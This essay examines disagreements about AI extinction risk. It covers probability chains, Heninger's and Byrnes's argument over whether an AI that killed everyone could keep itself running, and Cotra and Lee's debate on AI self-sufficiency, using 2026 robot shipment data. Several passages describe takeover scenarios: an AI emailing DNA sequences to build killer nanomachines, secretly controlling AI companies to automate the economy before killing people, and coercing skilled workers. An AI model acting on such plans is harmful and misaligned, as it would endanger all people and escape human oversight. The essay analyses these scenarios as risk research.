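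Soares also gave an example of a chain that runs in the other direction, where multiplying probabilities makes safety look unlikely. Someone might say that humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which Soares did not present as his own view, humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent.

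Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that it depends almost entirely on whether survival really requires all three. A mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He added that some claims do combine several unlikely events, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them on New Year's Day. Anyone estimating the probability of such a claim should multiply. He thought the case for AI risk has at least three separate parts: powerful AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve that problem.

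Carlsmith's three-step version also comes to about 5 per cent, but this is a weak defence, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions and says he had grown used to thinking in six steps. He also told Soares that he was thinking of revising his figure for the fifth premise, because a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be closer to total disempowerment than he had assumed.

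Even if a long list of premises pushes both people's totals down, the totals can still be roughly compared. Missing a cause that links several premises does more harm. Soares gave a higher number than Garfinkel on every line of the table, which would be a slightly odd coincidence if their six disagreements were unrelated. A shared cause is more likely. For example, someone who expects AI to become far more capable very suddenly will also expect less time to make it safe, fewer small disasters to learn from and a poorer chance of recovering. They will give high numbers to the third, fourth and fifth premises for the same reason, so the table will show one disagreement as three.

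Carlsmith suggested two possible links of this kind: a sudden leap in capability and general incompetence in the world's response. He advised turning such a cause into a premise of its own, and asked Soares how optimistic he would be if AI improved more slowly, or if it were harder for one system to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Two people who get a table like this one, with the same person higher on every line, would do well to stipulate the suspected cause in the same way before they argue about any single line.

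### Agreement given S is not agreement about S

After saying that the risk would be 40 per cent if S were true, Ben still thinks S has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, and his total is still 5.8 per cent. Ann would therefore be wrong to quote him as someone who takes the danger nearly as seriously as she does. Similarly, the commenter who granted that an AI with a solar panel and two robots could slowly rebuild industry had not said how likely any AI is to be in that position.

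The remaining gap between 0.5 and 0.4 may not be a disagreement. Carlsmith found that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, and that using low or high values for all six premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. If Ann's and Ben's estimates vary as much, their order on P(C|S) might well be reversed next week. Their difference of 0.7 in P(S) is much harder to explain by mood.

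They can also work out in advance how new evidence should change their totals. If Ben came to think that S was as likely as not, his total would rise to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.21, provided his other two numbers didn't change. But evidence for S would often change those numbers too. If Ben watched robots run a power station for a year without human help, he would think self-sufficient AI more likely, but he might also decide that AI was more capable in general, and so more likely to win a conflict with people. He would then have to revise his 40 per cent as well. So his estimate for a world where S is true may depend on whether he merely supposes S or imagines learning it.

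## What exactly are we supposing when we suppose that everyone dies?

Two people can seem to disagree about an imagined case when one supposes that it is true and the other imagines learning that it is true. This seems to have happened in another argument about everyone dropping dead, which started from a sentence by Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that very capable AI will kill everyone. He writes that losing a conflict with such an AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". The same item begins with the claim that a sufficiently capable AI with some way of influencing the world would easily acquire overwhelming powers "independent of human infrastructure". In his example, the AI uses nanotechnology. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix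 the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and attack on a timer. Whether or not any of this is possible, the AI in this scenario stops needing people before it kills them.

In a reply for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger quoted only the sentence about everyone falling over dead. He took it to describe an unstoppable catastrophe that comes without warning, and he asked what would happen to the AI next.

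### Heninger's argument

Heninger thinks that if everyone fell over dead in something like today's society, an AI that had killed them would lose too, because people maintain the system that keeps it running. People run the power stations that supply data centres with electricity, and they make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that can break. GPUs last about five to seven years, by his figures, and the supply chain for the most advanced ones is among the most complicated ever created. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of their knowledge is unwritten, because engineers acquire it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

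Heninger considers four objections. The first is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. He grants that it might, but says it would have to test its skills before it could be confident in them, and an AI that killed everyone without testing them would be risking its whole future. Robots with hands as good as a person's would greatly reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a skilled trade.

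Heninger says the AI could test the skills first, but people would detect this much more easily than a lie about its goals. Making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid would be hard to hide. He adds that people might ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for example by designing self-replicating spacecraft, which he calls an obviously dangerous request.

The third objection is that the AI could enslave the people with the relevant skills, or persuade them to work for it, until it learned to do without them. Heninger accepts this too, provided all the necessary people cooperate. He thinks getting them all to cooperate would be much harder than winning over a small group that the AI chose, since the experts live all over the world and may not share an ideology.

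The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that the view he is criticising assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it must survive to pursue. He doubts that AI will necessarily have such goals, but an AI without them would have less reason to seize power, which weakens the usual argument that it would want to kill everyone. He still sees some danger, because some people kill others and themselves, and an AI might do the same.

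Heninger concedes in these answers that an AI might learn to live without people, either by practising or by using human labour in the meantime, so he has not shown that killing everyone would always be suicide for the AI. He makes a better case that an AI could not kill everyone without warning, because the preparations would be large and physical.

Even that depends on what people would think the preparations were for. A comment under *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post about how AI might disempower humanity, describes an AI that secretly controls the leading AI companies and persuades one of them to let it build useful drones and robots, which then automate the economy. The commenter thinks the AI would finish this before killing anyone, because it would not want to inherit an economy that still relied on the workers it had killed. Everyone can see the preparations, but hardly anyone takes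 them as a warning, because the automation is profitable and impressive and many people are in favour of it.

### Two replies

Byrnes criticised the essay in a comment on the AI Impacts blog. He thought it was obvious that an AI seeking power would need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many. He wrote that the essay did little to answer this question because Heninger had made no effort to "think from the AI's perspective". In his view, someone who imagined being the AI and wanting to solve these problems would have noticed partial solutions that the essay overlooks. Byrnes suggested starting with a person who has the kind of influence that people might realistically give to AI within a decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking whether that person could do anything to make it easier for an AI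 to keep running without people.

The criticism is partly fair. Heninger discusses preparation mostly as practice, but a financial officer could also buy supplies. Spare chips, solar panels and robots in a warehouse would not replace the semiconductor industry, but they would give the AI more time to rebuild it, and ordering them in bulk might not look suspicious. However, Byrnes is asking about the years before the deaths, while Heninger's facts about grids and GPUs describe what would happen afterwards if nobody had prepared.

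Another commenter replied more briefly that anyone who imagines an AI that can make all humans drop dead instantly is already imagining one competent enough to have secured its independence. This commenter didn't think the scenario likely, and allowed that an AI might make mistakes no person would. But it seemed wrong to them to argue that an AI that capable could not support itself.

This and Heninger's argument can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Heninger supposes that everyone dies in roughly today's world and works out what happens to the AI, while the commenter works back from the deaths to the kind of AI that could have caused them. Heninger's argument even supports that inference, because if killing everyone too early would destroy the AI, an AI that plans ahead will wait until it can survive their deaths.

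### Observing and intervening

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an example about fleas in Boston Review, where he reviews a book on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. A healthy person may have more fleas than a sick one, because fleas leave a feverish body for a healthier host. Fleas are therefore a sign of health, but putting them on a sick person would not cure the illness. Finding fleas on a stranger is evidence about the stranger's health only if the observer didn't put them there.

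Pearl uses different notation for seeing and doing. P(y|x) is the probability of y for someone who sees that x is the case, and P(y|do(x)) is its probability if someone makes x the case. To work out the second, he draws arrows from causes to their effects and deletes every arrow that points to x, since the intervention has replaced x's usual causes. The arrows from x to its effects stay. Seeing and doing are the first two levels of a hierarchy that *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named after him. The third level is imagining that something in the past had gone differently, and one of Pearl's examples is whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him.

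Philosophers have long used Kennedy's assassination to show that a small change of grammar can change the question. Almost everyone accepts the sentence "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did," because they know that Kennedy was shot and that someone must have fired. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and a person who accepts it probably believes that a second gunman was ready. A listener judges the first sentence by treating Oswald's innocence as news while keeping the evidence that Kennedy was shot. To judge the second, the listener imagines that Oswald acted differently and works out what would have happened during the rest of the day.

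"If everyone fell over dead" is ambiguous in a similar way. Whether an AI can live without people affects whether it decides to kill them, and its decision affects whether they die. If we learned that everyone had died, we could therefore infer that the AI could probably live without people. But if we simply stipulate the deaths, regardless of what the AI decides, they are not evidence about the AI. Since everyone's death hasn't actually happened, supposing it doesn't require changing the past, and Pearl's second level is enough to describe what Heninger was doing.

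### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is self-sufficient at some future date, and that the chance it kills everyone is 10 per cent if it is self-sufficient but only 0.1 per cent otherwise, because most AI systems that still need people will leave them alive.

Now imagine 100,000 possible worlds that fit these figures. AI is self-sufficient in 5,000 of them and kills everyone in 500 of those. In the other 95,000, AI still needs people, and it kills everyone in 95. Someone who learns that AI has killed everyone must be in one of 595 worlds, and AI is self-sufficient in 500 of them, or 84 per cent. With S for self-sufficiency and K for the killing, the formula is:

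P(S|K) = P(K|S) × P(S) / [P(K|S) × P(S) + P(K|not S) × P(not S)] = 0.005 / 0.00595 ≈ 0.84

If we stipulate that everyone dies, then people die in all 100,000 worlds, whatever kind of AI those worlds contain. AI is still self-sufficient in 5,000 of them, so the probability that it is self-sufficient stays at 5 per cent. Two people who agree on every figure could therefore answer 84 per cent and 5 per cent to what sounds like the same question.

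In one intermediate case, a disaster unrelated to AI kills everyone in another 1 per cent of each group of worlds. That is 50 more worlds in the first group and 950 more in the second.

| What someone is told | Worlds where AI is self-sufficient | Worlds where it isn't | Chance that AI is self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI killed everyone | 500 | 95 | 84% |
| Everyone is dead, and nobody knows why | 550 | 1,045 | 34% |
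| An unrelated disaster killed everyone | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Suppose, by fiat, that everyone is dead | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

The last two rows agree because the disaster is equally likely in both kinds of world, so learning about it provides no evidence about AI. People can therefore suppose something without drawing conclusions about its causes by naming a cause that has nothing to do with the open premise. An engineered virus might not qualify, because worlds with very advanced AI probably also have better tools for engineering viruses.

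The 84 per cent figure depends on how careful the AI is. In the example, a self-sufficient AI is a hundred times as likely to kill everyone as one that still needs people. If AI systems were reckless, and those that still needed people had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, there would be 4,750 worlds in which such an AI did so. Learning that AI had killed everyone would then raise the probability that it was self-sufficient only from 5 per cent to about 10. The commenter who assumed that the AI had secured its independence was also assuming that it was prudent as well as powerful, whereas Heninger's remarks about murder-suicide concern an imprudent AI.

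The same ambiguity can make the arithmetic that people use to locate a disagreement misleading. In the invented dispute, Ann and Ben would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 and 40 per cent if they learned that S was true. Suppose someone instead asks Ben to imagine that today's AI became self-sufficient by magic and gained no other ability. He might answer 15 per cent, because such an AI would probably lose a conflict with people. If Ann still answers 50, the gap appears to be 35 points, almost exactly the gap between their totals. They would conclude that S has little to do with their dispute, when it accounts for most of it. If Ben put the 15 per cent into the formula, he would also get his own total wrong, at 3.3 per cent instead of 5.8.

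### Beliefs that change along with the stipulation

Readers of an imagined case fill in what the author left out, and changing one detail can change what they fill in. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, by the political scientists Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), examines this problem in surveys where researchers vary one feature of a story and compare the answers. Two versions of a story are information equivalent if readers of both hold the same beliefs about its background. If the versions aren't equivalent, a researcher can't tell whether the answers differ because of the feature or because of something readers inferred from it.

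Dafoe and his co-authors expected readers to use what they know about the real world. An earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey 2015), gives the example of a country with malaria, which most people will guess is in the tropics. A reader told that a country is a democracy will likewise guess that it is richer and more likely to be European.

They tested this in July 2015 on 3,080 Americans recruited online. Each read about a country that was six months from having its first nuclear bomb, and said whether the United States should attack its nuclear sites. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers also asked about ten background features: region, income, religion, race, oil reserves, military spending, and four kinds of tie with the United States (alliance, trade, investment and joint military exercises). These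 questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that people would be less likely to treat the features as results of democracy.

In the basic version of the story, the two groups' beliefs about the country differed on all ten features. People who read about a democracy thought the country more likely to be mainly Christian and white, wealthy, and an American ally, and less likely to have large oil reserves. If they were less willing to attack it, the reason might have been its form of government or any of these beliefs.

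Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to tell people that the situation was general and not about any particular country in the news. This made no real difference. Another was to add details about the country's military strength, its trade with the United States and whether the two were allies. This reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones such as investment, but people still drew different conclusions about region, income, religion, race and oil.

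The most effective remedy was to describe an accident that determined the country's form of government. Everyone read about a fragile democracy with a popular president, whose death would probably lead to a military coup. An officer shot at the president. Some readers were told that the bullet struck his head, he died and the army took over, and others that it struck his shoulder and the democracy survived. Where the bullet struck was little evidence about the country's religion or oil reserves, so readers had less reason to revise their beliefs about them. In the draft's analysis, the two groups' beliefs differed detectably on only three of the ten features (region, religion and race), and by much less than before. Describing the accident also reduced the differences on trade and alliances more than the remedy that stated those two features outright.

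People did make misplaced inferences, but all versions of the experiment still led to the same broad conclusion, that Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. An imagined case without a stated cause therefore doesn't necessarily mislead people.

Readers may also reinterpret a stipulation when the rest of the story makes it surprising. In the basic version, people who read that the country was a democracy and would remain one rated it only 3.3 on average, on a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic) where 6 or above counts as democratic. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that these readers also took into account that the country was building nuclear weapons and refusing to stop, and so thought of places like Russia and Iraq. Similarly, someone who reads that an AI still depends on people and has just killed them all may decide that it can't have been very dependent.

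Adding too many details can produce a combination that readers don't believe, such as a Western European democracy that applies Sharia law in criminal trials. A detail can also strengthen an unwanted inference. If the story were set in the Middle East, for example, learning that the country was a democracy would affect readers' beliefs about its religion even more, because the two are more closely connected there than in the world as a whole.

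Even when a story attributes an event to chance, readers can still infer other things from it. In another of the experiments, people imagined working for a firm that allotted free childcare places by lottery, and read that they had either won or lost. Winners and losers still drew somewhat different conclusions about the firm. Dafoe and colleagues suspect this was because the story did not give the odds, so a winner could assume that the firm offered many places, and a loser that it offered a few for publicity. An assassination attempt may also make people sympathise with a president who survives it. To check this, the researchers wrote a second story, in which a rebel shoots at a dictator and the dictator's death brings democracy, and got a similar result.

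These surveys were about politics, not AI. Two people in conversation can also ask each other what they have assumed, which survey respondents can't do. But they have to think of asking, and the researchers' review of published experiments suggests that even specialists often don't. Only 14 per cent of the experiments that used scenarios showed any awareness of the problem.

### Stating the cause and what stays the same

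Anyone who stipulates an event should say what caused it and what it leaves unchanged. For everyone's death, this produces at least two separate questions, and the first is about supposing:

> At noon tomorrow everyone dies of something that has nothing to do with AI. No AI expected or prepared for it, and every chip, robot and power station is as it was a minute earlier. How long does any AI keep running?

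Heninger's facts about the grid and the supply chain are directly relevant here. The date of the deaths matters because an answer that is right for tomorrow could be wrong for a world with a hundred million robots. The AI's lack of notice also matters, because an AI that expected the deaths could have bought spare parts.

The second question is about learning:

> At some time in the future, an AI that plans decades ahead decides to kill everyone and succeeds. What had it built by then, and who had noticed?

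Yudkowsky's nanotechnology, the useful robots in the forum comment, and Heninger's claim that people would see the preparations are all answers to this one. Two people might agree that AI would soon stop in the first case and still disagree completely about the second.

No known cause would kill everyone at once and spare every machine. A plague, for example, takes time to spread. An openly miraculous cause works better in a thought experiment because nobody can infer anything about AI from a miracle, but the person describing the case still has to say what the miracle leaves behind. When Byrnes later imagined everyone dropping dead, he gave no cause for the deaths, but he specified the chip, the solar panel and the robots, which resembles the remedy of adding background details.

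The questions about religion and oil suggest a quick check. Before two people argue about the imagined world, each can ask the other about something the stipulation should not have affected, such as how many robots existed the day before everyone died. If one says a few thousand and the other says a billion, they are imagining different worlds and should agree on the number before they go on.

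## Could AI keep itself running without people?

Byrnes and the commenter didn't have to name a year, so they could agree that an AI with one chip and two robots might rebuild industry while expecting it to take very different lengths of time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also imagines a world without people, but her question includes a date.

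In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (January 2026) defines a milestone that she hopes will cause less disagreement than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term so loose that people now argue about whether AGI already exists. A self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems and the physical things they rely on: chips, power, the industry that produces both, and robots to run that industry. The systems must be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. As a test, she imagines a plague that kills everyone in the first quarter of 2036. She thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient by then, and that it might be within five years.

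To pass the test, AI systems would have to avoid a shutdown, maintain their hardware and multiply. Lasting thirty years on salvaged graphics cards and then stopping would not be enough. With anything like today's hardware, they would need swarms of robots to repair and eventually replace power lines, chips and buildings. Cotra thinks they could begin to multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those savings would run out. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over the centuries they would have to find substitutes for exhausted materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

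An AI with the right abilities could also fail the test, because Cotra's definition of AGI takes into account how widely people have put AI to work. A similar definition proposed earlier by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not. If AI could run power stations but people were still running them on the day of the plague, it might not have enough robots in place to keep the grid going, though Cotra allows that it might improvise. She likes this feature because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate themselves as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, and says that anyone who strongly disagrees differs with her on something important about the future of AI.

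The plague strikes on a set date and presumably has nothing to do with AI, so the deaths are not evidence about what AI can do. But nobody will ever run the test, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few tasks and no one can tell how replaceable they are. Forecasters who want to check their views against events therefore have to agree beforehand on what they would expect to see.

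### Two forecasts

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, argued with Cotra about this on Twitter, and the magazine *Asterisk* then published their conversation as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* At the start, Cotra again says that self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

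Lee bases this largely on what he has seen as a reporter. Six years earlier he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability and thin profit margins. Driverless taxis were slow to arrive for another reason. Ten years ago the software at Waymo, which now runs such taxis, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take.

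Once somebody has a working robot with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. So most of his 50 years must come from the wait for that robot or from other obstacles.

### Good minds in today's bodies

Lee said on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Cotra asked him to suppose that it does, and that it can operate the robot bodies that exist today. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, and more each year, so she thought the remaining question was how many the AI would need.

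This case stipulates what the AI minds can do but not what the robot bodies can do, and Cotra and Lee disagreed about it. Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots aren't very useful today because their minds are poor, so better minds would make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the machines themselves fall short. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument, as she understood it, that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, and so can't train a robot on it. She had also heard the reply that other sensors could make up for this, as radar does in cars. Lee also objected that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after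 a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

Cotra then tried to hold the quality of the robot bodies constant as well. She asked Lee to suppose that everyone agrees the robots are as sophisticated as human bodies, and that production doubles every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. She asked whether it would then be right to extrapolate to the number that AI needs. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes very predictable once it starts, but said that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week still wouldn't be worth making. He had not taken "sophisticated" to include "durable", and Cotra had not specified it. Durability matters because a hundred million robots that each broke down once a week would need about 14 million repairs a day. If she had stipulated that the robots last for years, his answer would have shown whether he objected to the extrapolation itself.

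### The vanished chip workers

Lee proposed his own case, in which every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thought it could well take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Heninger had also stressed unwritten knowledge, but Lee's case isolates it better. Billions of intelligent people with good hands remain, along with the rest of the economy, so any failure to restart the factories would come from a lack of know-how.

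Cotra did not dispute his answer, but replied that AI would not be in the same position as those people. Companies might already have trained AI systems on the chip workers' tasks, because automating them is profitable. Or AI might have become so good at learning that it could start from the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. The two roughly agreed about the imagined case but disagreed about how well it represents the future, because Lee removes the workers from today's industry, while Cotra forecasts an industry that has spent ten years automating their jobs before they disappear.

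Whether that happens depends partly on money. Lee asked whether workers really limit a chip plant's output, since automating a plant without speeding it up would save only their wages. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so there will be great pressure to build more plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable and that people will try to automate the tasks that hold up production. But he guessed that most routine work in chip plants is already automated, and that the remaining workers are needed to fix breakdowns that require a specialist. He admitted that he didn't know the industry well.

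Collier added that chips are only part of the problem, since somebody also has to mine the ores and make thousands of components that are much less rewarding to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. She compares it to mental work, where engineers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but training on a very broad range of text later gave AI the ability to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. The analogy supports her only if physical work has an equally broad source of training.

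### People with earpieces

Cotra also asked about an easier milestone, an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people. They wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can tell them what to do. These people can do the physical work, so the remaining question is whether the AI knows enough to direct them.

Here they largely agreed. Lee thought an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He assumed that the people would be willing, though he hoped they wouldn't be. This is a considerable concession from someone who expects self-sufficient AI to take 50 years. It fits what he had said on Twitter about AI's mental abilities, as his doubts are mostly about its physical ones.

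Lee and Cotra disagreed about how many people the AI would need. Lee said tens of millions. He argued that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Cotra said she meant millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with thousands of people filling the gaps, as in an almost fully automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee rejected this too, because someone has to repair cables up telephone poles and in crawl spaces. He added that if a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99 per cent of a job, a person has to be at that mine for the other 1 per cent. He didn't know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

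Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today to keep running, and Lee accepted that figure. They disagree about how fast it will fall and where it will stop. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, because an AI that needs only a few thousand people might coerce them or find enough willing helpers. Lee's example of a mine in Chile partly answers this, since the helpers would also have to be in the right places.

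None of these cases covers Cotra's other route to self-sufficiency. She thinks AI far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and never need humanoid robots. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but finds it plausible that this would take decades. Cotra and Lee could have assumed that such machines are impossible, as Byrnes and the commenter did with nanotechnology, and then forecast again. They didn't, so some of the gap between 10 years and 50 may come from their disagreement about this route rather than about robots.

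### What would change their minds

Collier asked what the two would expect to see in the next two or three years. Cotra wants one graph of how fast robot hands are improving and another of humanoid robot production. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, because if so, the obstacle is cost rather than a lack of know-how. If general-purpose robotics made no progress, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

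Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He said rapid growth in their numbers would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Plenty of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee and Cotra would interpret the spread of non-humanoid robots differently. Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, and to hire people for the last few per cent of each job. If these machines spread widely while humanoid robots stayed rare, that would confirm his view that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation of the industries that AI depends on as support for her view, though she accepts that the last step might need humanoid robots or something more exotic.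 She wants somebody to map those industries and work out how many people could die today without affecting AI. Changes in that number would be better evidence than a count of robots, since they would reflect the effects of both kinds of machine.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

The number of humanoid robots is growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that over 22,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. By the end of September, Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

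Other sources give different shipment figures for the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000, from the market researcher IDC. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone. One reason to be careful with these figures is that companies don't agree on what a humanoid robot is. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots that have a human-shaped torso but move on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

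If production doubled every year from 50,000 robots in 2026, factories would have made about 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion around 2040. The first total is the lower of the two figures Lee mentioned. The forecasters expect slower growth. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, an increase of about 70 per cent a year. If that rate continued, factories would have made about 29 million by the end of 2036. Both calculations assume that no robot wears out.

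The number of robots shipped so far supports Cotra's position, but how they are being used does not. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data. Only 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. This appears to contradict a Smart Analytics Global figure, quoted by WAM, that over 70 per cent went to industrial and commercial uses, though "commercial" might include robots that perform or greet customers for money. In December, IT之家 reported that Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse work as at the proof-of-concept stage.

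Shipment figures also can't settle Lee's question about repair, because they don't show how many robots still work a year later. AgiBot, which had made 20,000 robots by September, said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype, designing for mass production and organising long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". The company thinks its sales show that it can meet them, but sales are better evidence that it can produce robots than that it can maintain them.

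City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, has made more than 15,000 robot hands and that its newest model can sense touch over its whole surface. If so, that partly answers the worry about sensors, but it doesn't show that the hand can do a mechanic's work. An independent test on a range of ordinary repairs would be better evidence of that than the number made.

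Toyota is trying to record unwritten skills. Its robot ELEY, which has two-fingered arms, learns from workers who repeat a task while wearing attachments shaped like its fingers, according to Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*. In one trial, it could fold a T-shirt almost without mistakes after practising 1,500 times over two weeks. This is a small example of what Cotra expects companies to do with chip workers' knowledge before it can be lost. But ELEY spent two weeks on one simple task, and the skills Lee has in mind include dealing with rare faults.

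Toyota's larger plans look more like Lee's prediction. The company estimates that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial machines (La Opinión, *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028*, 2026). By comparison, manufacturers sold about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional service work in 2025. Toyota also intends its robots to work alongside people.

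Evidence about chip plants is thinner. In July an AgiBot representative said the company planned to move into semiconductor packaging and testing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Packaging and testing come after the circuits have been etched, so robots could take over both without doing the work that Lee thinks is hardest to replace. The same report gives some support for Cotra's view. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running on a factory line, but only one or two weeks to copy it. That suggests skills can spread quickly once a robot has them, though copying a workstation is easier than setting up a robot for a different job.

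### Firing the staff

Cotra also uses removal tests in which most people stay alive. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that the leading AI company fires its entire technical staff. If its technical progress slows by less than 25 per cent, AI research is fully automated by her definition, although she calls the threshold arbitrary. The miners, electricians and chip workers keep their jobs, so the test isolates research ability, and AI could pass it without any useful robots.

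She then distinguishes three thresholds that apply to any industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce anything at all without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play. Farming has not reached adequacy, because if magic stopped everyone from doing farm work, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100 per cent. A machine can be extremely valuable well before adequacy. Farms would probably lose over 90 per cent of their yields without modern machinery.

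Cotra thinks AI systems are just short of adequacy in AI research. If AI agents replaced all the researchers, she expects they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she wouldn't be very surprised if they could already make slow progress. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations, would follow because the resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

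Lee could accept Cotra's whole timetable for research and still reject the last step, so a successful staff test would tell them little about their main disagreement unless the AI researchers soon began to produce better robots. The thresholds also matter when people compare forecasts. A barely self-sufficient AI population would be close to adequacy in production, so people could still be enormously useful to it when they died. Someone who understood "AI that doesn't need people" to mean supremacy would give a much later date than Cotra, even if they agreed with her about everything else. She notes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

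### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on how AI could kill every human being. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought people would survive a nuclear war, but could not rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases, or from the secret production of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

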